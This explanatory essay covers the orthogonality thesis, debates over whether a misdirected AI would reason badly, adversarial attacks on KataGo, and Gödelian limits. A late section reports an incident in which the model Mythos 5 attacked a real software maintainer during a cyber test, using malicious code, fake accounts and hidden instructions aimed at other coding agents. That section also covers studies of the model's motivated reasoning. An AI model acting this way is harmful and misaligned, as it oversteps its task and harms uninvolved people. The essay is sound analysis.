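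Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a short argument for this view and calls it "Hume's dilemma". If the paperclip-maker changes its final goal for a reason, that reason came from some other standard it already cared about, and that standard was its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has not learned anything.

Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to AI in *The Superintelligent Will*. Under his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An AI could use this skill to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

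The orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

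*General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis by describing what someone must believe to deny it. AIXI, the theoretical agent that ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, works with any utility function. Suppose an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources, tried to design a smaller agent that had the same goal and could exist in the real world. Someone who denies the thesis must believe that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a human society that worked on the problem for a million years.

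A stronger objection to the thesis is that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, even if their designers knew about the convergence and tried everything to prevent it. *General purpose intelligence* quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

These arguments concern which agents could exist, not which ones people are likely to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolution shaped intelligence and values together, so that what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. By the same reasoning, a language model trained on human writing might pick up human values along with skills. That would make a paperclip-maker less likely, but not impossible.

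The case for AI risk needs only a modest version of the thesis. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly puts it, training an AI to be very good at finding means to ends does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) also accepts the thesis, and uses "wisdom" for the separate ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

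### Future Tuesdays and a coherent Caligula

Philosophers have tested these claims on imaginary people with strange desires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about all of his future except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. He knows that the agony will hurt, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

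Parfit thought this man was irrational, and that some desires are therefore irrational in themselves. Bostrom does not take a side, but says the man could still predict and plan perfectly, and so could be highly intelligent in the sense the orthogonality thesis requires.

The philosopher Sharon Street replied to Parfit in 2009 by imagining the case in detail. A woman, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. But her Tuesday self will remember the plan and try to escape. Street describes her as at war with herself. Petersen argues that this conflict makes Hortense incoherent, and that she fails even by Bostrom's standards, since Bostrom expects intelligent agents to protect their goals from change.

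Street also described someone whose indifference causes no such conflict. Every Tuesday he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk, and he plans accordingly. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this man does not suffer on Tuesdays, and so is not indifferent to Tuesday suffering.

Chappell proposed a cleaner test, in which a machine will make the man suffer either intensely on Tuesday, while convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderately on Wednesday. If he truly doesn't care about Tuesdays, he will pick the first, and Chappell finds this no less irrational. But the man need not be logically inconsistent. He satisfies the axioms if he adds up his pains and pleasures, gives every Tuesday a weight of zero, and keeps to this ranking all week.

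In 1999 the American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a worse character, a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to maximise suffering and is thoroughly coherent about it. Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics" and accepts that they are possible. In her view, a person's reasons come from what that person already values. A woman who values counting blades of grass above all else has a reason to buy a calculator, even if she doesn't realise it. This view implies that Caligula has a reason to torture people, and many philosophers think that refutes it. Other people's values would still give them strong reasons to stop him.

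Followers of Immanuel Kant deny that Caligula could be fully coherent. Many moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, think he could be coherent but would be making a moral mistake. They can accept the orthogonality thesis without giving up moral truth.

### The Kantian argument

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known modern version of Kant's position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) presents it, her argument runs roughly like this:

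1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To act on it as rational agents, they have to endorse it.
2. They endorse it in the light of how they see themselves. Someone who sees herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover has reasons that come from each role.
3. The roles give her reasons only because she endorses them. So everything she values depends for its value on her ability to reflect and choose, which Korsgaard calls "humanity".
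4. If she values anything, she must therefore value her own humanity.
5. Other people have the same ability, so she must value theirs too or be incoherent.

Korsgaard thinks a member of the Mafia fails as a rational agent, even if he is loyal to a strict code, because he cannot justify his conduct by principles that apply to everyone.

Some critics reject the fourth step, because something can be a condition of value without having value itself. A medal for bravery would mean little without the war in which the soldier won it, but nobody has to value the war. Others argue that Korsgaard tacitly assumes that humanity is valuable, as a moral realist would.

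Gibbard's Caligula is a problem for the last step because he could value his own ability to reflect and choose while caring nothing for anyone else's. He would contradict himself only if he had to value that ability wherever it occurs, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

Street rejects the whole approach. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, reports that for Street, practical reasoning in general commits people to hardly anything, and their reasons depend on the values they happen to start with. Walden looks for a middle way in habits that are neither part of all reasoning nor mere preferences, such as joining the queue at a museum without ever considering walking past it. If some moral reasons rest on such habits, those reasons may apply to people who share the habits but not to a machine that lacks them.

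Korsgaard replies that her principles are part of what makes something a rational agent, just as giving shelter is part of what makes something a house. The philosopher David Enoch objected that one could then be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't aim to follow those principles, and asked why anyone should mind being one. His objection matters for AI because a system can be dangerous without qualifying as a rational agent in Korsgaard's sense, just as the Mafioso doesn't qualify but still gets people killed.

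### Petersen's argument from learning goals

Petersen tries to reach a similar conclusion from claims that Bostrom largely accepts. He argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human abilities, would have to work out what its goal is, and that this could make it ethical:

1. Even "make paperclips" is vague. Staples might count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can ever use because all the paper and people have gone into making them.
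2. Programmers cannot settle every such question beforehand, so the AI has to learn what its goal is.
3. The best way to learn is to look for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else the AI believes and wants.
4. A coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves. Software can copy itself and split, so the AI will find no sharp line between its future selves and its successors.
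5. It will also find no sharp line between its own goals and those of its predecessors, including the people who designed it. Their goals therefore help to determine its own, and so do the goals of everyone connected with them.
6. Looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals is ethical reasoning, or very close to it.

In the third step, Petersen answers Hume's dilemma by arguing that coherence is a standard an agent can use to improve its goals, but is too formal to be a goal itself. When Dickens's Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think his values have changed and the new ones are better. Petersen rejects the reply that Scrooge wanted to be happy all along, because he thinks "happiness" is too vague to have guided Scrooge.

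Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because these claims would all have to be true. He also concedes that someone might define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, which would leave the AI nothing to learn.

The fifth step is the weakest. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to make its successors want them too, because that will produce more paperclips, but it has no such reason to adopt its designers' goals. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led their ancestors to reproduce, and they still use contraception. An AI could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips without caring about the reason.

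### The argument from moral truth

If there are moral truths, a superhuman reasoner might discover them much as it discovers mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. To conclude that such an AI would be safe, one needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants.
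2. Any good enough reasoner would discover them.
3. Anyone who knows them will act on them.
4. Acting on them would be good for people.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the first three premises together "the Moral Realism Tall Order". *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds the fourth and describes betting humanity's future on such premises as folly.

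Street rejects the first premise. Philosophers who accept it may still doubt the second, because Caligula and the grass-counter can reason flawlessly and miss the truth. Defenders of the second premise answer that an AI able to master calculus should be able to master ethics too. But mistakes in mathematics often lead to contradictions that a reasoner can find, and Caligula's values do not contradict each other. Defenders therefore have to say that reasoning also lets a thinker see some truths directly, for example that pain is bad whatever the day of the week. Bostrom answers that an agent might plan perfectly and still lack the ability to do this.

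Hume's followers reject the third premise. Häggström imagines an AI that wants only to win at Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and might respond "so what?" Those who accept the premise can reply that knowing an act breaks a rule is different from knowing it is wrong, and that only knowing it is wrong has to motivate.

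The fourth premise could be false even if the others are true. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. An AI that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the AI uses the other hundred billion galaxies to maximise pleasure. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* points out that an AI that followed Kant would not kill people or lie to them, but might not care whether they flourish.

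The argument succeeds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives the first premise a 70% chance, and each later one a 70% chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all four about a 24% chance ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$).

### "Intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that any goal can go with one kind of intelligence, but deny that this supports the usual case for AI risk. They set out that case as follows:

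1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

An argument is valid only if its key words keep the same meaning throughout. "Banks lend money, and this river has two banks, so this river has two things that lend money" is invalid because "bank" changes meaning.

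Müller and Cannon think the meaning of "intelligence" changes in the same way. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, such as reflecting on their goals. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If they are right, the second premise does not show that the AI in the first could have any possible goal.

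They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the second premise, because a person raised to count grains of sand could think it over and stop, and a superhuman mind should be able to as well.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise. Chess programs already play far better than people, but they have no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, such a program would have to realise that it could win more games by taking over the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. They argue that an AI able to widen its view like the general should also be able to ask whether winning matters, because it would be arbitrary to suppose that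 a Go program could think "I cannot win if I am turned off" but not "some things are more important than winning at Go".

Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. The Go program can consider any of these thoughts without accepting them, just as a clever agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and conclude that it is not. If "more important" means "leads to more wins at Go", then by the program's own standard nothing is more important than winning. If someone asks the paperclip-maker to preserve ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and will almost always keep the goal it has.

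Häggström describes one exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip-maker agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The paperclip-maker agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases that depend on the AI's environment to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version holds that this is true in at least one. Cases like the blackmail example count against only the strong version.

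With Häggström's reply, the argument holds for an AI that has a fixed final goal and judges everything by it. He admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that such goals can be stable, which the argument from moral truth denies. Müller and Cannon are also right that people revise their goals. Häggström's explanation is that people do not clearly know what they want, so they try one aim after another until something suits them.

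Current language models may be more like people than like the paperclip-maker. *Incoherent Values?* found that their preferences conflict in many details, so a model that reflected on its goals might well change them. But these changes might not be improvements, since a model could resolve a conflict by dropping the kinder of two preferences.

Häggström, who credits the idea to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles on one. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal. If the first three premises about moral truth hold, it can settle on only one. There may also be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, some good for people and some not, in which case developers would have to make sure that an AI starts near a good one.

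## Whether an AI that reasons badly about its goals would be too weak to be dangerous

Developers could give an AI a bad goal by accident, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, becoming more intelligent would not correct it. Some critics think such an accident would be fairly harmless, because an AI that got its goal so badly wrong would get most other things wrong too, and people could easily stop it.

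### An AI that likes smiles

In 2001 the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Developers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures. They would then build this recogniser into a more intelligent machine, which would get a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not.

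Yudkowsky objected that the recogniser might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. While the AI was weak, it could earn rewards only by pleasing the people around it, so it would seem to work well. Once it could build things molecule by molecule, it could earn far more by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) replied in a series of emails that Yudkowsky's argument assumes an AI that is intelligent enough to rule the world but cannot tell a smiley face from a human being. He thought these assumptions contradicted each other, and he accused Yudkowsky of relying on the principle of explosion, writing that "inconsistent assumptions can be used to demonstrate anything".

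Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can tell them apart by comparing their pixels. But nothing in a picture determines whether it should count as a smile, and training examples leave many possibilities open. Take images with only four pixels, each black or white. There are $2^4 = 16$ such images and $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the images, $2^6 = 64$ ways of sorting them still fit every label. With $n$ pixels and $k$ labelled images, the number that fit is

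$$2^{\,2^n - k}$$

An image of 256 by 256 pixels has $n = 65{,}536$, so no realistic number of labels would do much to narrow down the possible ways of sorting such images. Learning systems can still generalise because they favour some ways of sorting over others, much as people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But a system may not favour the ones people would.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that may not be true. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on new photographs from the same collection but failed in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty forest pictures on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect clouds.

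Hibbard agreed that "classify" was the better word. But he argued that almost everyone agrees on what counts as a human being, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do. By then he had also dropped the idea of a fixed recogniser, and wanted the AI to keep learning from people what happiness is.

Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same problem, because the AI might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He later added that an AI that correctly ignored drawings and dolls might still produce as many smiling human faces as it could.

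Hibbard was right that a very capable AI could learn what people mean by a human face. But in his 2001 design, developers train the recogniser early and then freeze it, while the rest of the system keeps learning. The rest of the system could learn to distinguish a smiley face from a person and still be rewarded for making smiley faces. Yudkowsky's assumptions are therefore consistent for that design. They are harder to combine in Hibbard's later design, where the recogniser improves along with the rest of the system.

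### Loosemore's argument

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) extended Hibbard's objection to a family of scenarios. The one in the title comes from Gary Marcus. Programmers tell an AI to maximise human pleasure, and it decides to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Everyone protests, and the programmers explain that this isn't what they meant, but the AI goes ahead.

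Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, sets out the argument most fully. It runs roughly like this:

1. An AI able to overpower humanity would be intelligent enough to know that its reasoning can go wrong. Some of its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short.
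2. When everyone protests, including the people who wrote the program, the AI has overwhelming evidence that its plan results from an error.
3. The AI carries out the plan anyway, as if its conclusion could not be wrong.
4. It therefore contradicts itself, because it knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible.
5. An AI that ignored such a large contradiction here would probably have ignored others throughout its development.
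6. An AI like that would never have become intelligent enough to overpower anyone.

Loosemore uses the name "doctrine of logical infallibility" for the assumption that an AI would never reconsider a conclusion it had reached. Such an AI could still be uncertain. It might conclude that the drip is 90% likely to be the best plan, but no objection or new context would then make it question its reasoning. Loosemore later wrote that Omohundro, whose predictions he was criticising, had readily accepted this description when they met.

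Loosemore claims only that this AI fails by ordinary standards of logical consistency. He does not claim that a clever AI would see that drugging people is wrong, so his argument does not rely on moral truth.

He blames the doctrine on an old picture of AI, which he calls "canonical logical AI". Such a system resembles McCarthy's advice taker, except that it chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. If the programmers define "happy" badly, the mistake affects everything the system does.

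Loosemore contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. For example, happy people usually smile, but they also tend to choose what makes them happy, and they object to strangers drugging them. A drip might satisfy the constraint about smiling but would violate the others, so the system would reject it without needing a rule about drips. Loosemore counted about seven billion general intelligences of this kind, all of them people, and none of the logical kind.

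People show that a mind can reason badly about its goals and still be intelligent, but they are weaker evidence that such a mind is safe. Doctors and officials have often forced cruel treatments on patients in the belief that they were helping, despite loud protests.

Loosemore also predicted that a badly designed AI would repair itself. Developers who were close to building a human-level AI of the logical kind would ask it to help redesign itself. It would notice the contradiction, predict that it would become unstable, and recommend a design based on constraints. The new design would give final authority to "checking code", which compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they want.

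Yudkowsky had called it an extremely good idea to write code that makes an AI check with its programmers, but he warned that an AI told to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would not check with them before doing that. The answer depends on how the developers write the check. An AI forbidden to act without permission would need permission to rewire anyone, but an AI trying to get as much approval as possible could get it by rewiring people. Loosemore is right that developers could choose the permission rule, though they would also have to define permission so that the AI could not get it by lying.

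Loosemore's argument is weaker when he adds that a large contradiction will eventually spread through an AI's knowledge and make it fail. That happens to a system that draws every conclusion classical logic allows, but other systems can limit the spread. The constraint-based systems he favours should be especially good at this, since they are designed to satisfy only most of their constraints.

### Knowing what people meant, and caring about it

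The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He pointed out that an AI can know what people want without wanting it itself. It might correctly believe that its programmers meant something different by "happy" and that the drip horrifies them. If its goal is to raise dopamine levels, this belief gives it no reason to stop, though it may give it a good reason to keep the plan secret.

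One reader of Loosemore's essay added that an AI built to maximise a faulty definition of benevolence would not switch to the definition its programmers intended, for the same reason that Häggström's paperclip-maker keeps its goal.

Bensinger saw a problem with the obvious solution of telling the AI to do what its programmers mean. They would have to write this instruction into the first version of the system, before it understood much. A superintelligence that developed from it might know exactly what they had meant, but too late to help them write the original code. If the first version had the instruction slightly wrong, it would improve itself towards the wrong target.

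He also expected an AI's abilities to improve more easily than its goals. When a program crashes, its author learns that something is wrong, but a wrong answer to an ethical question gives no equally reliable signal.

Loosemore protested that Bensinger had misread him. He was objecting to his opponents' picture of an AI that reasoned absurdly about happiness and brilliantly about everything else, not arguing that an AI too stupid to understand an order to be friendly would be too stupid to be dangerous. To stop people switching it off, for instance, the AI they imagined would have to understand a great deal about what people want and fear. He asked why anyone would expect it to pass tests like that while "flunking the first test like a village idiot", and he thought his opponents should have to explain this.

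Other commenters distinguished between never doubting one's conclusions and never doubting one's goals. An AI whose goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a sample could be humble about all its beliefs. It would listen to an engineer who warns that a pump is about to fail or a chemist who says it has misread the sample. But it would ignore arguments about true happiness or human rights, because they have no bearing on whether the chemistry matches.

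Loosemore's argument has a serious problem. Yudkowsky and Bensinger assumed an AI that never doubts its final goal, not one that never doubts its conclusions. An AI that never doubted its conclusions would contradict what it knew about itself, but an AI can think "I am often wrong" and still want as much dopamine in the world as possible without any contradiction.

Loosemore answered that the doctrine was just a label for the behaviour his opponents predicted, in which an AI sees that its programming is leading to disaster and carries on regardless. But this behaviour is illogical only if the disaster matters by the AI's own standards.

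Whether people's protests matter to an AI's reasoning depends on its goal. If the goal is to make people happy in the ordinary sense of the words, whatever that turns out to involve, their protests are evidence about how to achieve it, and an AI that ignored them would be reasoning badly. If the goal is a fixed measurement, such as a dopamine level or the output of a smile recogniser, the protests are irrelevant. Loosemore mostly had the first kind of goal in mind and his opponents the second. Neither side showed that the other's kind of AI was impossible, so the answer depends largely on which kind developers build.

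### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Loosemore's claim that a system with one glaring weakness will have many others, and so never become powerful, is easier to test. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, by having it practise against a copy that could not learn from its losses. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

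The attacker won by placing a small group of stones where KataGo would surround them, then gradually surrounding KataGo's ring of stones, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo usually didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save its stones. Giving KataGo much more time to search helped, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

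The trick is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

KataGo's developers then tried to fix the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested their fix and two others by training a new attacker against each:

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
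| Training KataGo on positions that contain the trick | 91% |
| Repeatedly training attackers and retraining KataGo against them | 81% |
| Using a different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The repairs stopped some of the old attacks but did not teach the programs the general idea that a surrounded ring is in danger.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its copies hardly ever tried to surround a ring, so the weakness rarely made it lose and training left it in place. Loosemore asked why an AI would fail badly on one kind of problem and not on the others. The answer is that training tends to remove mistakes that lower a system's score and leave the rest. Language models can be uneven too, as their results on *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

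However, Loosemore's imaginary AI ignores evidence that it is fallible, which KataGo cannot do because it has no beliefs about its own fallibility. The weakness also made KataGo beatable, which partly supports the view that people could defeat a flawed AI. But the researchers could play as many practice games as they liked against an opponent that never changed, and people facing a dangerous AI might not have that opportunity.

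### What language models understand

Modern language models have settled part of the dispute in favour of Hibbard and Loosemore. They learned human concepts from a vast amount of human writing, and they classify most ordinary cases much as people do. If you ask a current model whether putting everyone on a drip by force would count as making people happy, it will explain why not, and it will usually bring up consent without being asked about it.

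Models now also have a good grasp of words like "happy" and "harm" before developers train them to behave in a particular way, because they are first trained to predict text. Bensinger instead imagined programmers writing a goal into a system that did not yet understand it. Developers can even use a model's understanding in the later training. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to principles written in plain English, then trained it on the improved answers.

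Bensinger's other point still holds, because a model can understand what its developers want and still learn to do something else. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people excessively, even though it could have explained why flattery isn't the same as help. One likely cause was that OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra source of reward. This is close to Hibbard's original proposal, with a thumbs-up in place of a smile.

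Language models therefore make an AI that takes its instructions too literally less likely than Yudkowsky's early examples suggested. If a model misbehaves, it probably won't be because it mistook a drawing for a face. Getting a model to act on what it understands is the harder problem.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to study this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

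In the worst run, Mythos 5 attacked a software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. During the attack, the model described the maintainer, a real person, as a simulated character. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

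In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had understood the situation better. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated internet responses, or asked it about the situation.

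With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of the exercise. But when it went on with the task instead of answering, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

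Most of the other models in this comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Anthropic found something similar when it investigated another incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

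These results fit poorly with Loosemore's expectation that an AI that disregarded overwhelming evidence against its plan would be incompetent in general. Mythos 5 disregarded such evidence and went on planning the attack skilfully. The results do not quite match Bensinger's picture either. In many replays, the models attacked without mentioning in their written reasoning that they might harm anyone, although they could give the right answer when asked. Cherniak's trumpet player similarly did not think of his landlord while he played.

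When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. These are three that Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated:

- The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI. (Many human programmers have such files.)
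- The dates on the site were in 2026, so the site must be fake. (It was 2026.)
- A fair exercise would never require an attack on a real person, so this person could not be real. (This assumes that the exercise required the attack.)

Järviniemi and colleagues found that every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. If the errors had come from general weakness at reasoning, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task. They have only indirect evidence for this explanation because they do not know the details of the training.

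If they are right, reasoning badly about a goal does not have to make an AI weaker. Training should correct a false belief about how a program works, because that belief would cause Mythos 5 to fail at its task. But training may encourage a false belief that nobody will get hurt, which removes a reason to stop. That belief can also hide the problem from anyone monitoring the model's reasoning, since the reasoning describes a harmless exercise.

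To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
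| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models could reflect better behaviour, but those models also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, so the rates may be quite different for other kinds of work.

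The evidence here does not support Loosemore's prediction that a flawed AI would ask for a redesign. Mythos 5 could recognise the attack as harmful when questioned, but this did not lead it to change course in the replays. In the simulated scenarios, it was most often held back by obstacles such as a blocked email connection or a test to keep automated programs from opening accounts. A more capable model might get past such obstacles while reasoning just as badly about whether it should.

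## Limits set by what a system can prove

Mythos 5 reasoned badly about whether its target was a real person, and a better reasoner would have avoided those mistakes. Other limits apply even to a machine that never errs. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some questions about whole numbers unanswered. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded from this that no machine can match the human mind. Others have worried that an AI could never justify building a better version of itself. Both arguments depend on whether a system has to prove something before it can know it or act on it.

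### Gödel's theorems

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer can check whether any proposed proof follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* roughly states it, is that any consistent formal system able to carry out a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete. The proof constructs a statement that the system cannot settle:

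1. A computer can store any statement or proof as a file. A file is a string of bits, and so a number. (Gödel had no computers and used a different code.) "This is a proof of that statement" then becomes a claim about two numbers, which the system can check by arithmetic.
2. Gödel found a way to write an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly if the system has no proof of G.
3. Suppose the system has a proof of G. It can check that proof, so it can also prove that G has a proof. But this amounts to the negation of G, so the system is inconsistent.
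4. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true.
5. If the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove the negation of G either. (In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a similar statement for which consistency is enough.)

The second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen, 1998) explains how this follows from the first theorem. The system can carry out most of the argument above, and so can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

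This limit affects real software, such as the proof checker con-leche, whose guarantee holds only if set theory is consistent. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable because Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

Whether a statement is provable depends on the system. Adding G as an axiom gives it a one-line proof, but the enlarged system has a new unprovable statement. Even the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for ordinary mathematics, leave some truths about whole numbers unproved. The theorems do not apply to every subject. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms, and so does Euclidean geometry.

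### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued that Gödel's theorem puts human minds beyond any machine:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce the statement G for that system.
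3. A person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.
5. The same argument works against any other machine.

Programming the machine to accept G does not answer Lucas's argument, because it creates a different machine with a different G. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes an attempt to give the machine a method for adding infinitely many such statements at once. Lucas replied that this method would still leave one out.

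Most critics reject the third step. A person can prove that if the machine is consistent, then G is true, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the machine is consistent. If the machine reasons exactly as people do, this means knowing that human reasoning is consistent. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the paper came out.

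Even very careful logicians can easily be wrong about whether a system is consistent. In the 1890s Gottlob Frege published axioms from which he meant to derive arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. Someone who applied Lucas's method to Frege's system before then would have concluded that its G was true. But G was false, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including G.

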